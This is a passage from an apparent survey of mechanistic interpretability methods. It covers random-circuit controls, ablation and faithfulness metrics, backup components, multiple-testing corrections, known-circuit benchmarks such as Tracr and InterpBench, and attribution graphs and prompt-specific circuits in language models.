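Component type matters as much. A random draw of 24 components from Gemma 2 2B would contain fewer than three MLP blocks on average, whereas Li and Subramani's circuits of that size consisted almost entirely of them. Ablating such a circuit removes most of the model's MLP computation, so the circuit would look far more necessary than its control because of general damage to the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first described the IOI circuit, reports that GPT-2 small could no longer do the IOI task when all MLP blocks after the first were knocked out.

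Matching the types solves the problem but may leave little difference between the circuit and its controls. If a circuit contains nearly all of the model's MLP blocks, every matched control must too. Ablating either will probably do similar damage, in which case ablation at this level of detail can't distinguish the circuit from the model's MLP blocks in general.

Controls made of edges must also be connected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared their subject–verb agreement circuits with random circuits of the same number of edges, which scored between 0 and 0.004. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living from non-living things, found gaps of 86 to 94 points between the faithfulness of its circuits and that of randomly sampled edges. These controls are easy to beat because they may contain no complete path from input to output. In GPT-2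 small, at most about one in 200 random draws of 68 edges from the model's 32,491 contains such a path. Without one, nothing about the clean prompt reaches the output, and the score is zero by construction. Shi and colleagues avoid this by building their random circuits from complete paths, but they match only the number of edges, not the types of component.

A stricter control also matches the size of the disturbance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper on the IOI task, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an effect of removing three attention heads depended on which heads they were. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the model's output. The severity of the intervention can't explain a result that survives this comparison.

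Finally, a researcher can run the whole discovery procedure on a network with random, untrained weights. This tests the procedure itself, whereas comparison with random circuits in the trained network tests only the circuit it found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

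### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The scores in all these comparisons depend on how the researcher ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-evaluated the IOI circuit. The original evaluation kept the circuit's heads at specified token positions and replaced all other heads with their mean activations. With this method, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name.

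| Change to the method | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Higher; median well above 100% at the specified positions |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower; significant for nodes but not for edges |
| Ignore the specified token positions | Lower |
| Compute the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Higher |

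The first change is the most awkward, because the original paper described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it as a set of nodes. An edge-level test fits the claim better, but it makes the circuit look stronger than the full model. Node-level tests also distort the result, because they keep every connection that leaves a retained node.

The last change is whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. When the model's difference on a prompt is close to zero, the percentage for that prompt can be very large, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. Results also vary widely around the more cautious average of 87%,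 since the circuit exceeds the model's difference on some prompts and falls well short on others.

The replacement value can change what accuracy counts as total failure. In one task, Pythia 2.8B predicts whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing all the activations with their means reduces accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduces it to 0%, because the model outputs the other athlete's sport. A circuit with 33% accuracy has therefore recovered none of the model's performance under the first method but some of it under the second.

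Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation, like the corrupted prompt, helps define the task. In IOI, mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only needs the components that determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that supply it. They found the same dependence in one of the Tracr models. The connection that carries token positions belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, but not when its value is replaced with one from another prompt, because the positions are the same in both prompts.

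Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe these replacements as different amounts of one intervention. They study neurons whose activation differs between a true statement and a matching false one. If v is the replacement value, m the midpoint between the neuron's two normal activations, and Δ its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one, the dose is

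λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false by setting the activation to the pair's midpoint, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, zero ablation gives a dose of −5 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron far past its normal value for a false statement. On the false statement, the dose is +5, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs. For example, if a pair has activations of 6 and 5.5 and the dataset mean is 5, replacing the activation on the true statement with the mean gives a dose of −3.

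A circuit and its random controls must receive the same kind of ablation and be scored with the same metric. The result still holds only for that combination of ablation and metric. A circuit that beats its controls under both mean and resample ablation has much better support than one reported only under whichever of the two gave the higher score.

### Backup components

A circuit can contribute to a model's output and still fail a test of necessity. *Interpretability in the Wild* identified "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output. Knocking out all of these heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads, called backup name movers, took over. Someone who tested only the name movers might have concluded that the model hardly used them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behaviour for whole layers during factual recall, where one attention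 layer increased its contribution after another was removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the fall in that logit after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the model rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before the output, rather than from a backup component. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains.

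Self-repair makes partial necessity harder to demonstrate, and it can cause a circuit to fail the independence test because the rest of the model can still do the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore proposed a further criterion, completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit, and K any group of components in the circuit. The circuit is complete if

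|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every choice of K. If K is the set of name movers and C leaves out the backups, the circuit collapses without K while the full model carries on, and the large difference reveals that something is missing. There are too many groups to check them all. For the published circuit, which includes the backups, random groups and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a targeted search found groups with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

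Gong and colleagues find the missing parts directly by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. Removing three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, but removing them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. The ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the 16 matched sets were removed instead of the name movers, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. The 94% is partly circular, because the original researchers had also identified backups by their large effect after the knockout. In a second experiment that avoids this circularity, holding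 the highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs while removing the name movers sharply reduced performance.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on in response to damage. On a task of judging statements true or false, they varied the strength of the signal in the one or two neurons that carried most of the answer and measured how much each downstream unit contributed. In 68 of 81 cases, the contribution followed a straight line with a reliably non-zero slope, and 52 of these units were "counterweights" that opposed the answer less as the signal weakened. In Gemma 2 9B, one counterweight's contribution went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 when they pushed the signal well beyond its opposite value. On this account, ablation only weakens an opposition that already existed in the intact model. Seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach behaved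 this way, and they studied no other tasks. On either account, a small drop after ablation doesn't show that a component is unimportant, so the researcher should repeat the necessity test with likely backups removed as well.

### Correcting for many tests

Studies of code models can easily involve dozens of tests, one for each construct. At the 5% level, a circuit with no real effect has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive in one test. Over fifteen independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

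1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 0.54

A researcher who tests fifteen constructs and reports the one that seemed to work is therefore more likely than not to have a positive result to report, even if none of the circuits is real.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.05 / 15, or about 0.0033. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it misses many real effects. Shi and colleagues use it when they test a circuit's edges for minimality. Rejecting the null hypothesis in that test means that an edge is unnecessary, so the correction favours the circuit by requiring stronger evidence against each edge as the number of edges grows.

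The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k / m. The largest rank at which the p-value is no greater than its threshold is the cut-off, and every result up to that rank counts as significant. With invented p-values for six constructs:

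| Rank | Construct | p-value | Threshold | Below threshold? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `import` | 0.004 | 0.0083 | yes | yes |
| 2 | `break` | 0.019 | 0.0167 | no | yes |
| 3 | `for` | 0.024 | 0.0250 | yes | yes |
| 4 | `assert` | 0.031 | 0.0333 | yes | yes |
| 5 | `while` | 0.047 | 0.0417 | no | no |
| 6 | `pass` | 0.380 | 0.0500 | no | no |

The cut-off is rank 4. `break` counts as significant although its p-value is above its own threshold, because a larger p-value further down the list meets its threshold. Without correction, `while` would also count as significant, and under Bonferroni only `import` would. The standard guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Tests on one model with the same random controls are not independent, so a researcher should check that their dependence is one of the kinds the guarantee covers.

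Bayat Makou and colleagues applied this correction when they looked for differences between word-frequency bands in five Pythia models. Only one model showed a significant difference, with a corrected p-value of 0.023. This was the smallest of the five p-values, so it corresponds to an uncorrected value of about 0.005.

The number of controls also limits how small the p-value can be. If the researcher ranks a circuit among 100 random ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Meeting a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0033 would take at least 299 controls. The correction should also count unreported tests. Three replacement values, two metrics and a choice between nodes and edges give twelve versions of the same experiment. If the researcher runs all twelve and publishes only the best, a correction that leaves out the other eleven is too weak.

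### Passing on the original prompts

Random controls vary the circuit while the prompts stay the same. Suppose the import circuit is really a detector for the word `import` that makes module names more likely to come next. On a set of import statements, the circuit reproduces the model's predictions, ablating it ruins them, and each of its edges contributes. Random circuits with the same number of heads and MLP blocks do much worse, so the circuit passes every test. Drawing ten thousand more random circuits would only make the p-value smaller. Testing on new import statements from the same template wouldn't help either, because they all contain `import`.

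Shi and colleagues note that their tests assume a fixed experimental setup and that conclusions can differ considerably between setups. To expose the keyword detector, the researcher has to keep the circuit fixed and change the text, for example by running the same ablation on checker prompts. If the circuit still pushes the model towards module names on those prompts, it responds to the word rather than the construct.

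## Tests on models whose circuit is known

Both Tracr circuits passed Shi and colleagues' three tests against an ideal circuit. Because these circuits are correct by construction, this is also evidence about the tests, which should accept true circuits and reject false ones. Nobody can check whether they do so in GPT-2 small, because its true circuits are unknown. Circuits found by hand are a poor substitute for known ones. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) measured how often GPT-2 small gets the IOI task wrong when one component's activation is replaced with its activation from another prompt. Some components outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP block's activation led to a wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the reference version of the circuit excludes this block.

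### Compiling a program into weights

One solution is to build a model around a known circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool of the same name that does this without training. It builds the model from a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each token position separately, as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation chooses positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

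One example program computes what fraction of the previous tokens are "x". Tracr converts the program to a graph and determines which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, assigns these to layers in the right order, gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and sets the weights. The resulting model has one MLP block that marks every "x" with a 1 and one attention head that averages the marks. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fraction. The model also contains an attention layer and an MLP block that do nothing and are there only because the architecture requires them.

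The circuit is therefore certain, but the weights are very unlike those of a trained network. Most weights and activations are zero, and no two variables overlap in the residual stream, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into the same dimensions. A discovery method could do well on such a model because the model contains nothing outside the circuit.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original model. The compressed model seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number instead of in a separate dimension for each position. The program therefore no longer described exactly how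 the model produced its outputs.

### Training a network to implement a chosen circuit

InterpBench, the collection that Gupta and colleagues built, takes a different approach. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. For each RASP program, they start with the Tracr model H and create a larger transformer T with randomly initialised weights. They assign each attention head of H to a random head in the same layer of T, and each MLP block to the MLP block in that layer. The remaining components of T should play no part in the task. Training then draws pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s, and reduces three losses in turn:

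- interchange loss: Loss( H(b; V ← s), T(b; V′ ← s) )
- strictness loss: Loss( y, T(b; U ← s) )
- behaviour loss: Loss( y, T(b) )

Here y is the correct answer for b, V is a component of H, V′ is its counterpart in T, and U is a component of T without a counterpart. The notation "V ← s" means the model processes b while V takes its activation from a run on s. The interchange loss trains V′ to do the same job as V. The strictness loss trains the model to give the correct answer for b regardless of which input U's activation comes from, and the behaviour loss trains it to do the task when there is no intervention.

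Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss to an existing method. Without it, a network can satisfy the other two losses while components outside the intended circuit affect the output, and they found many such components in networks trained with the original method. In the 17 models they examined that were trained with the strictness loss, swapping the activation of any one outside component changed the output at most 9% of the time, and almost never in most of the models.

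This holds only for swapped activations. A component that adds the same constant on every input satisfies the strictness loss, but zero ablation removes the constant. In one model, setting the median component outside the circuit to zero changed the output for 75% of inputs. Replacing all the outside components at once, with either zeros or their means, also caused large drops in accuracy, especially in models that output a number. The standard sufficiency test can therefore reject a circuit that researchers deliberately trained into the model. Gupta and colleagues accept that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

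InterpBench models have weights much closer to those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr models do, and this affects the ranking of discovery methods. An earlier comparison that included Tracr models found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which learns which components to mask. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly the better of the two (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. But Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the InterpBench models, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores on the interventions. This puts gradient-based methods at a disadvantage that they may not have in ordinary models.

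### How much of the circuit do the methods recover?

The usual measure of recovery is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. For their 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained one model with the InterpBench method to implement the simplified IOI circuit. They also tested each method on ordinary language models, measuring the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes. A smaller gap means the circuits are closer to the full model.

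| Method | AUROC, known IOI circuit | Distance, IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over input embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
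| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Even with the best AUROC, 0.81, an average of 19% of the edges outside the true circuit rank above any given edge in it. If 10 edges out of 1,000 belong to the circuit, that is about 188 false edges, so most of the ten highest-ranked edges could be wrong.

The two columns also rank the methods differently. Patching every edge separately gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than chance. The method is slow, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples. Information flow routes, which only compare the vectors that components write and read, did as well on the known circuit as the version of EAP-IG with the best overall results in ordinary models. Faithfulness may be a poor guide to whether a method has found the true edges, or one small model may not be enough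 to judge the methods by. A single known circuit can't show which explanation is right, and the 0.44 for random scores suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little.

Later work has improved faithfulness scores but has added less evidence about whether methods recover the known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight new discovery methods from three teams on the same benchmark. Several beat the older methods on faithfulness in some models, for example by averaging the scores of several methods or by dropping edges whose effect changed sign between samples. The paper reports no known-circuit score for the new methods, so 0.81 was still the best such score in that comparison.

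### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

All these scores rest on the assumption that there is one right circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

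They first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left on the test inputs. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer on every input. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, working from the inputs towards the output. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and AND if it is between 1 and 2. They followed up both readings and dropped one only if it left some later neuron without a consistent interpretation. This left 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

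Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the neurons. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate steps. They took two candidate algorithms and tried to match their intermediate steps to groups of neurons. To test a match, they gave an intermediate step its value from another input, gave the matching neurons their activations from that input, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still produced the same output. They found 159 matches that passed every such test, with some for each algorithm, so by this standard the same network implements two different algorithms.

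No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700.

Lenient criteria explain some of this abundance. The search counted a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection as two, and it did not test whether any circuit was necessary. A minimality test would remove the padded versions, although Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Reading every neuron as a gate also increases the number of interpretations. The neuron in the example counts how many inputs are 1, and this description would replace both the OR and the AND. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because each passed a causal test at every intermediate step.

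### Does it matter if several circuits pass?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. If two circuits gave the same results under every possible intervention, choosing between them would make no practical difference.

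But each of the 85 circuits only had to reproduce the network's answers when everything outside that circuit was removed. Suppose two circuits in a code model can each predict module names after `import` without the other. Either circuit is enough to predict the model's output on similar prompts, but a researcher who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both, since whichever is left intact could keep producing it.

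Another objection is that toy networks exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four inputs, so a neuron takes few distinct values and several gates can easily fit them. The experiments give this some support, since networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, which should reduce the number of explanations, but they also have far more components, which should increase it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

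Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to logic gates, although the part they searched was as small as the XOR network. Bayat Makou and colleagues found some evidence of the problem in language models too, as repeated extractions in Pythia models produced different circuits that performed the same function.

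### From a known circuit to an unknown one

Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small models won't give faithful results in large ones. A failure counts against a method unless small gradients or a shortage of examples explain it. A success shows that the method can find a circuit of roughly that size when the model has one and uses little else for the task.

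A naturally trained model may not meet these conditions. It may spread a behaviour so widely that no small circuit exists, but a top-K% rule will still return one. It may also have backup components like those for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. InterpBench models are unlikely to have them, because a backup that restored the original answer after a swap would increase the interchange loss. A high AUROC on InterpBench therefore doesn't show that a method works when a model has backups, and it isn't evidence that any particular circuit the method finds in GPT-2 or a code model is correct.

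We have also learned little so far from known circuits about the artefacts that matter most for shared circuits. Each InterpBench model performs only one task, so a high score can't show that a method separates a task's own components from those that serve many tasks, such as Li and Subramani's 17. The RASP models also learn from randomly sampled inputs, so a keyword or template has little chance to stand in for the behaviour.

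Gupta and colleagues suggest training models that implement many circuits at once. A researcher could use the same technique to build in a keyword confound, by training a small model on Python code with one circuit that responds to the word `import` anywhere, another that responds only to import statements, and a few components that serve both. Extracting a circuit from import statements alone would then show whether the extraction method can tell the three groups of components apart.

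## Circuits extracted from single prompts and compared

Most discovery methods average each edge's score over a dataset and return one circuit for all its prompts. If this produces a circuit of thirty components for import statements, every statement may use all thirty, or half the statements may use fifteen and the rest the other fifteen. The average would look the same in both cases. Researchers can instead trace a separate circuit for each prompt and measure which parts recur, although the result depends on how they trace the circuits and decide that two parts are the same.

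### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a single-prompt circuit whose main nodes are features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The training rewards accuracy and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token.

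Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly. It adds the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in and keeps the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values from the original run. Features then influence one another linearly, and the edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

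A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w is the combined strength of all linear paths from s to t. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input. The remaining nodes are the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors and the possible next tokens.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so pruning keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. For one prompt asking for an acronym, a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, the default of 0.8 left 55, and 0.7 left 27. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from the graph's own features and tokens, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58.

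The graph describes the replacement model, so it has to be tested against the original. Ameisen and colleagues change the activations of a group of features in the original model, usually to the negative of their normal values, and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit and others compute the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the size path mostly intact. Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first.

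These tests are fairly coarse. They usually change several features at once, in whichever layers give the largest effect, and the predictions become much less accurate many layers downstream. They also keep the attention patterns fixed, so neither the graph nor the test can reveal a mechanism that works by changing where the model attends. For example, when "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", Haiku's graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which is the essential part of the induction circuit.

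### From one graph to many

Each graph explains only one prompt. Its attention patterns and errors come from a single run, and it normally omits features that were inactive in that run, even if their inactivity mattered. We therefore can't infer how the model handles `import numpy` from the graph for `import os`.

To pool graphs, a researcher has to decide which nodes count as the same. A node is a feature at a particular token position, and the same word may come third in one prompt and seventh in another. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating factual knowledge in attribution graphs, therefore adds up each feature's scores over all positions in a prompt and normalises the total by the prompt's median. It then combines the totals for m phrasings of one fact with a power mean,

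( (1/m) · Σ Φ(p)^ρ )^(1/ρ)

where Φ(p) is the feature's normalised score on phrasing p. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Their ordinary averages are equal. With ρ = ½ the first feature scores 1 and the second 0.25, but with ρ = 2 the second scores 2 and comes out ahead. The choice of ρ thus decides whether the pooled circuit favours recurring features or occasional strong ones. The method also discards any feature that moves in different directions on different phrasings, so the agreement in direction among the remaining features is not evidence of a shared circuit.

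Pooling also needs a baseline. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) pools graphs from 100 prompts for each of several concepts, such as toxicity and sentiment. The graphs explain a linear probe's output rather than the model's next token. The features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, which the paper interprets as a common core beneath varied circuits. But a feature active on almost any text would also beat a random one, so a fairer baseline would be features equally active on unrelated prompts. Recurrence was strongest for toxicity and sentiment, where it came from features for specific words, a pattern that a keyword artefact would also produce.

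The opposite error is to miss a mechanism that does recur. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Someone who counted only identical features would conclude that the prompts share no mechanism for "during". Ameisen and colleagues therefore group related features by hand into "supernodes", but a researcher who expects a shared mechanism could assemble one this way from different features on each prompt. Fixing the groups on some prompts and testing them on others would reduce this risk.

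A researcher can also avoid single prompts by reading the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights. Many of these connections are irrelevant, because two features can be strongly connected without ever being active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore reweight each connection by how strongly the two features are active together over a dataset, which is similar to averaging many graphs. The dataset matters again here, because a template that makes two features active together will strengthen their connection.

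### Repeating the analysis with other settings

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and pools results across analysis settings. It prunes one attribution graph with several pairs of node and edge thresholds and counts how often each edge survives. Edges that survive every time form the core, other edges that survive at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. Parekh combines strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse, because if the settings simply became stricter, the core would equal the result of the strictest setting and the repetition would add nothing.

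On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output shifted towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched for influence. A comparison of edge weights was less clear. In Gemma 2 2B, the core from five settings carried more of the graph's total edge weight than the same number of random edges on only 20 of 50 prompts. The core from nine settings did so on 37. All the settings prune the same graph, so an edge that exists only because of the transcoder or the prompt's wording can survive all of them.

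Changing the feature dictionary is a more demanding test. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied graphs built from sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into features. The autoencoders in the main experiments keep only the 16 highest-scoring of 32,768 features and set the rest to zero. Across five pairs of public autoencoders, removing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept in 74% to 89% of cases. When Li transferred a graph between autoencoders trained with different random seeds, much of it disappeared, and the missing part lay on features just below the cut-off.

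Some disagreement between dictionaries is therefore an artefact of the selection rule. The same rule could make a feature seem absent from one prompt and present in the next even though its score barely differed. Recording how close each feature came to the cut-off would distinguish these near misses from features that play no part. Researchers could also extend Parekh's counting to dictionaries by training several, building a graph with each, and keeping the connections that recur. But they would first have to match features across dictionaries, and matching too loosely would create false agreement, while matching too strictly would hide real agreement.

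### Prompt families in indirect object identification

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace the part that attribution graphs leave out, namely why each head attends where it does. Their method, ACC++, needs no transcoder and no corrupted prompts. Suppose a head attends from token d to token s. Its attention score before normalisation is

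x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s) = Σ σ(k) · (x(d) · u(k)) · (v(k) · x(s)), summed over k

where x(d) and x(s) are the residual-stream vectors of the two tokens, and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of Ω, which splits it into pairs of directions u(k) and v(k) with strengths σ(k). Since x(d) is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the score divides into many small contributions, each from one component along one direction. Franco and colleagues call these contributions candidate signals.

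ACC++ starts from the components that directly promote the correct answer. For each attention head it traces, it ranks the candidate signals with integrated gradients and removes them one by one until the head's attention to s falls below a threshold τ. The removed signals become edges of the circuit. ACC++ does the same for the token s, then repeats the process for the attention heads that sent the signals, working back through the model. Each removal only requires recalculating one head's attention, so the method needs activations from only one run.

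In the IOI task, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 edges in GPT-2 small, 76 and 147 in Pythia-160M, and 87 and 215 in Gemma 2 2B. The previous version of the method returned 205, 123 and 688 nodes, respectively. The removed signals cause a head's attention but do not necessarily cause the final answer, though ablating groups of them often measurably affected IOI performance too.

Franco and colleagues compared circuits across prompts that varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. "ABBA" prompts repeat the second name, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". "BABA" prompts repeat the first name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly, measured the Jaccard overlap between each pair of circuits, and grouped similar circuits by hierarchical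 clustering. An edge counted as shared only if it used the same direction in both circuits.

GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA family and a BABA family, with no clear subgroups for wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed a larger number of small families that followed the wording. The clustering didn't use the labels, so the match between labels and families is evidence of real structure in the traces. An artefact is also less likely because the same method and prompts grouped the circuits differently in each model.

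In GPT-2 small, BABA and ABBA prompts use the same name mover, head 9 in layer 9, but it receives different signals in each. In a BABA prompt, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". In an ABBA prompt, the correct name comes first, and the name mover relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. Comparing only the components would count this head as shared and miss the difference in its inputs.

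The evidence for the signal descriptions is weaker than the evidence for the families. A language model both wrote the descriptions and judged how well they fitted. The descriptions passed a significance test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, so two families could share sources that the circuits don't include.

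A further experiment used mGPT, a multilingual model, with prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with their syntactic distance and at 0.88 with their distance in the language family tree. Four languages give only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues describe the result as suggestive.

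### Circuit stability and generalisation

If circuits differ between kinds of prompt, the difference may tell us something about how well the model handles the task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares subtasks rather than single prompts. For each subtask s, the "soft circuit" c(s) gives every edge a score, which is the average change in a performance metric when that edge is ablated. Sun doesn't have to choose a cut-off, because the comparison uses all the scores. A model is ε-circuit stable if

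inf E[ K(c(s), c(s′)) ] > ε

where K measures the similarity of two soft circuits, E is the average over pairs of subtasks drawn in proportion to their frequency in the task, and inf is the lowest value over the different ways of dividing up the task. Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation for K, so two soft circuits are similar if they rank the edges in a similar order.

In the main worked case, Gemma 2 2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. Linking subtasks whose soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families:

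- both numbers have the same number of digits
- the numbers differ in length by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks belong to one family, and as the threshold approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own family. But the main groups persisted over a range of thresholds, and they also appeared in a two-dimensional map of the soft circuits, which was made without any threshold.

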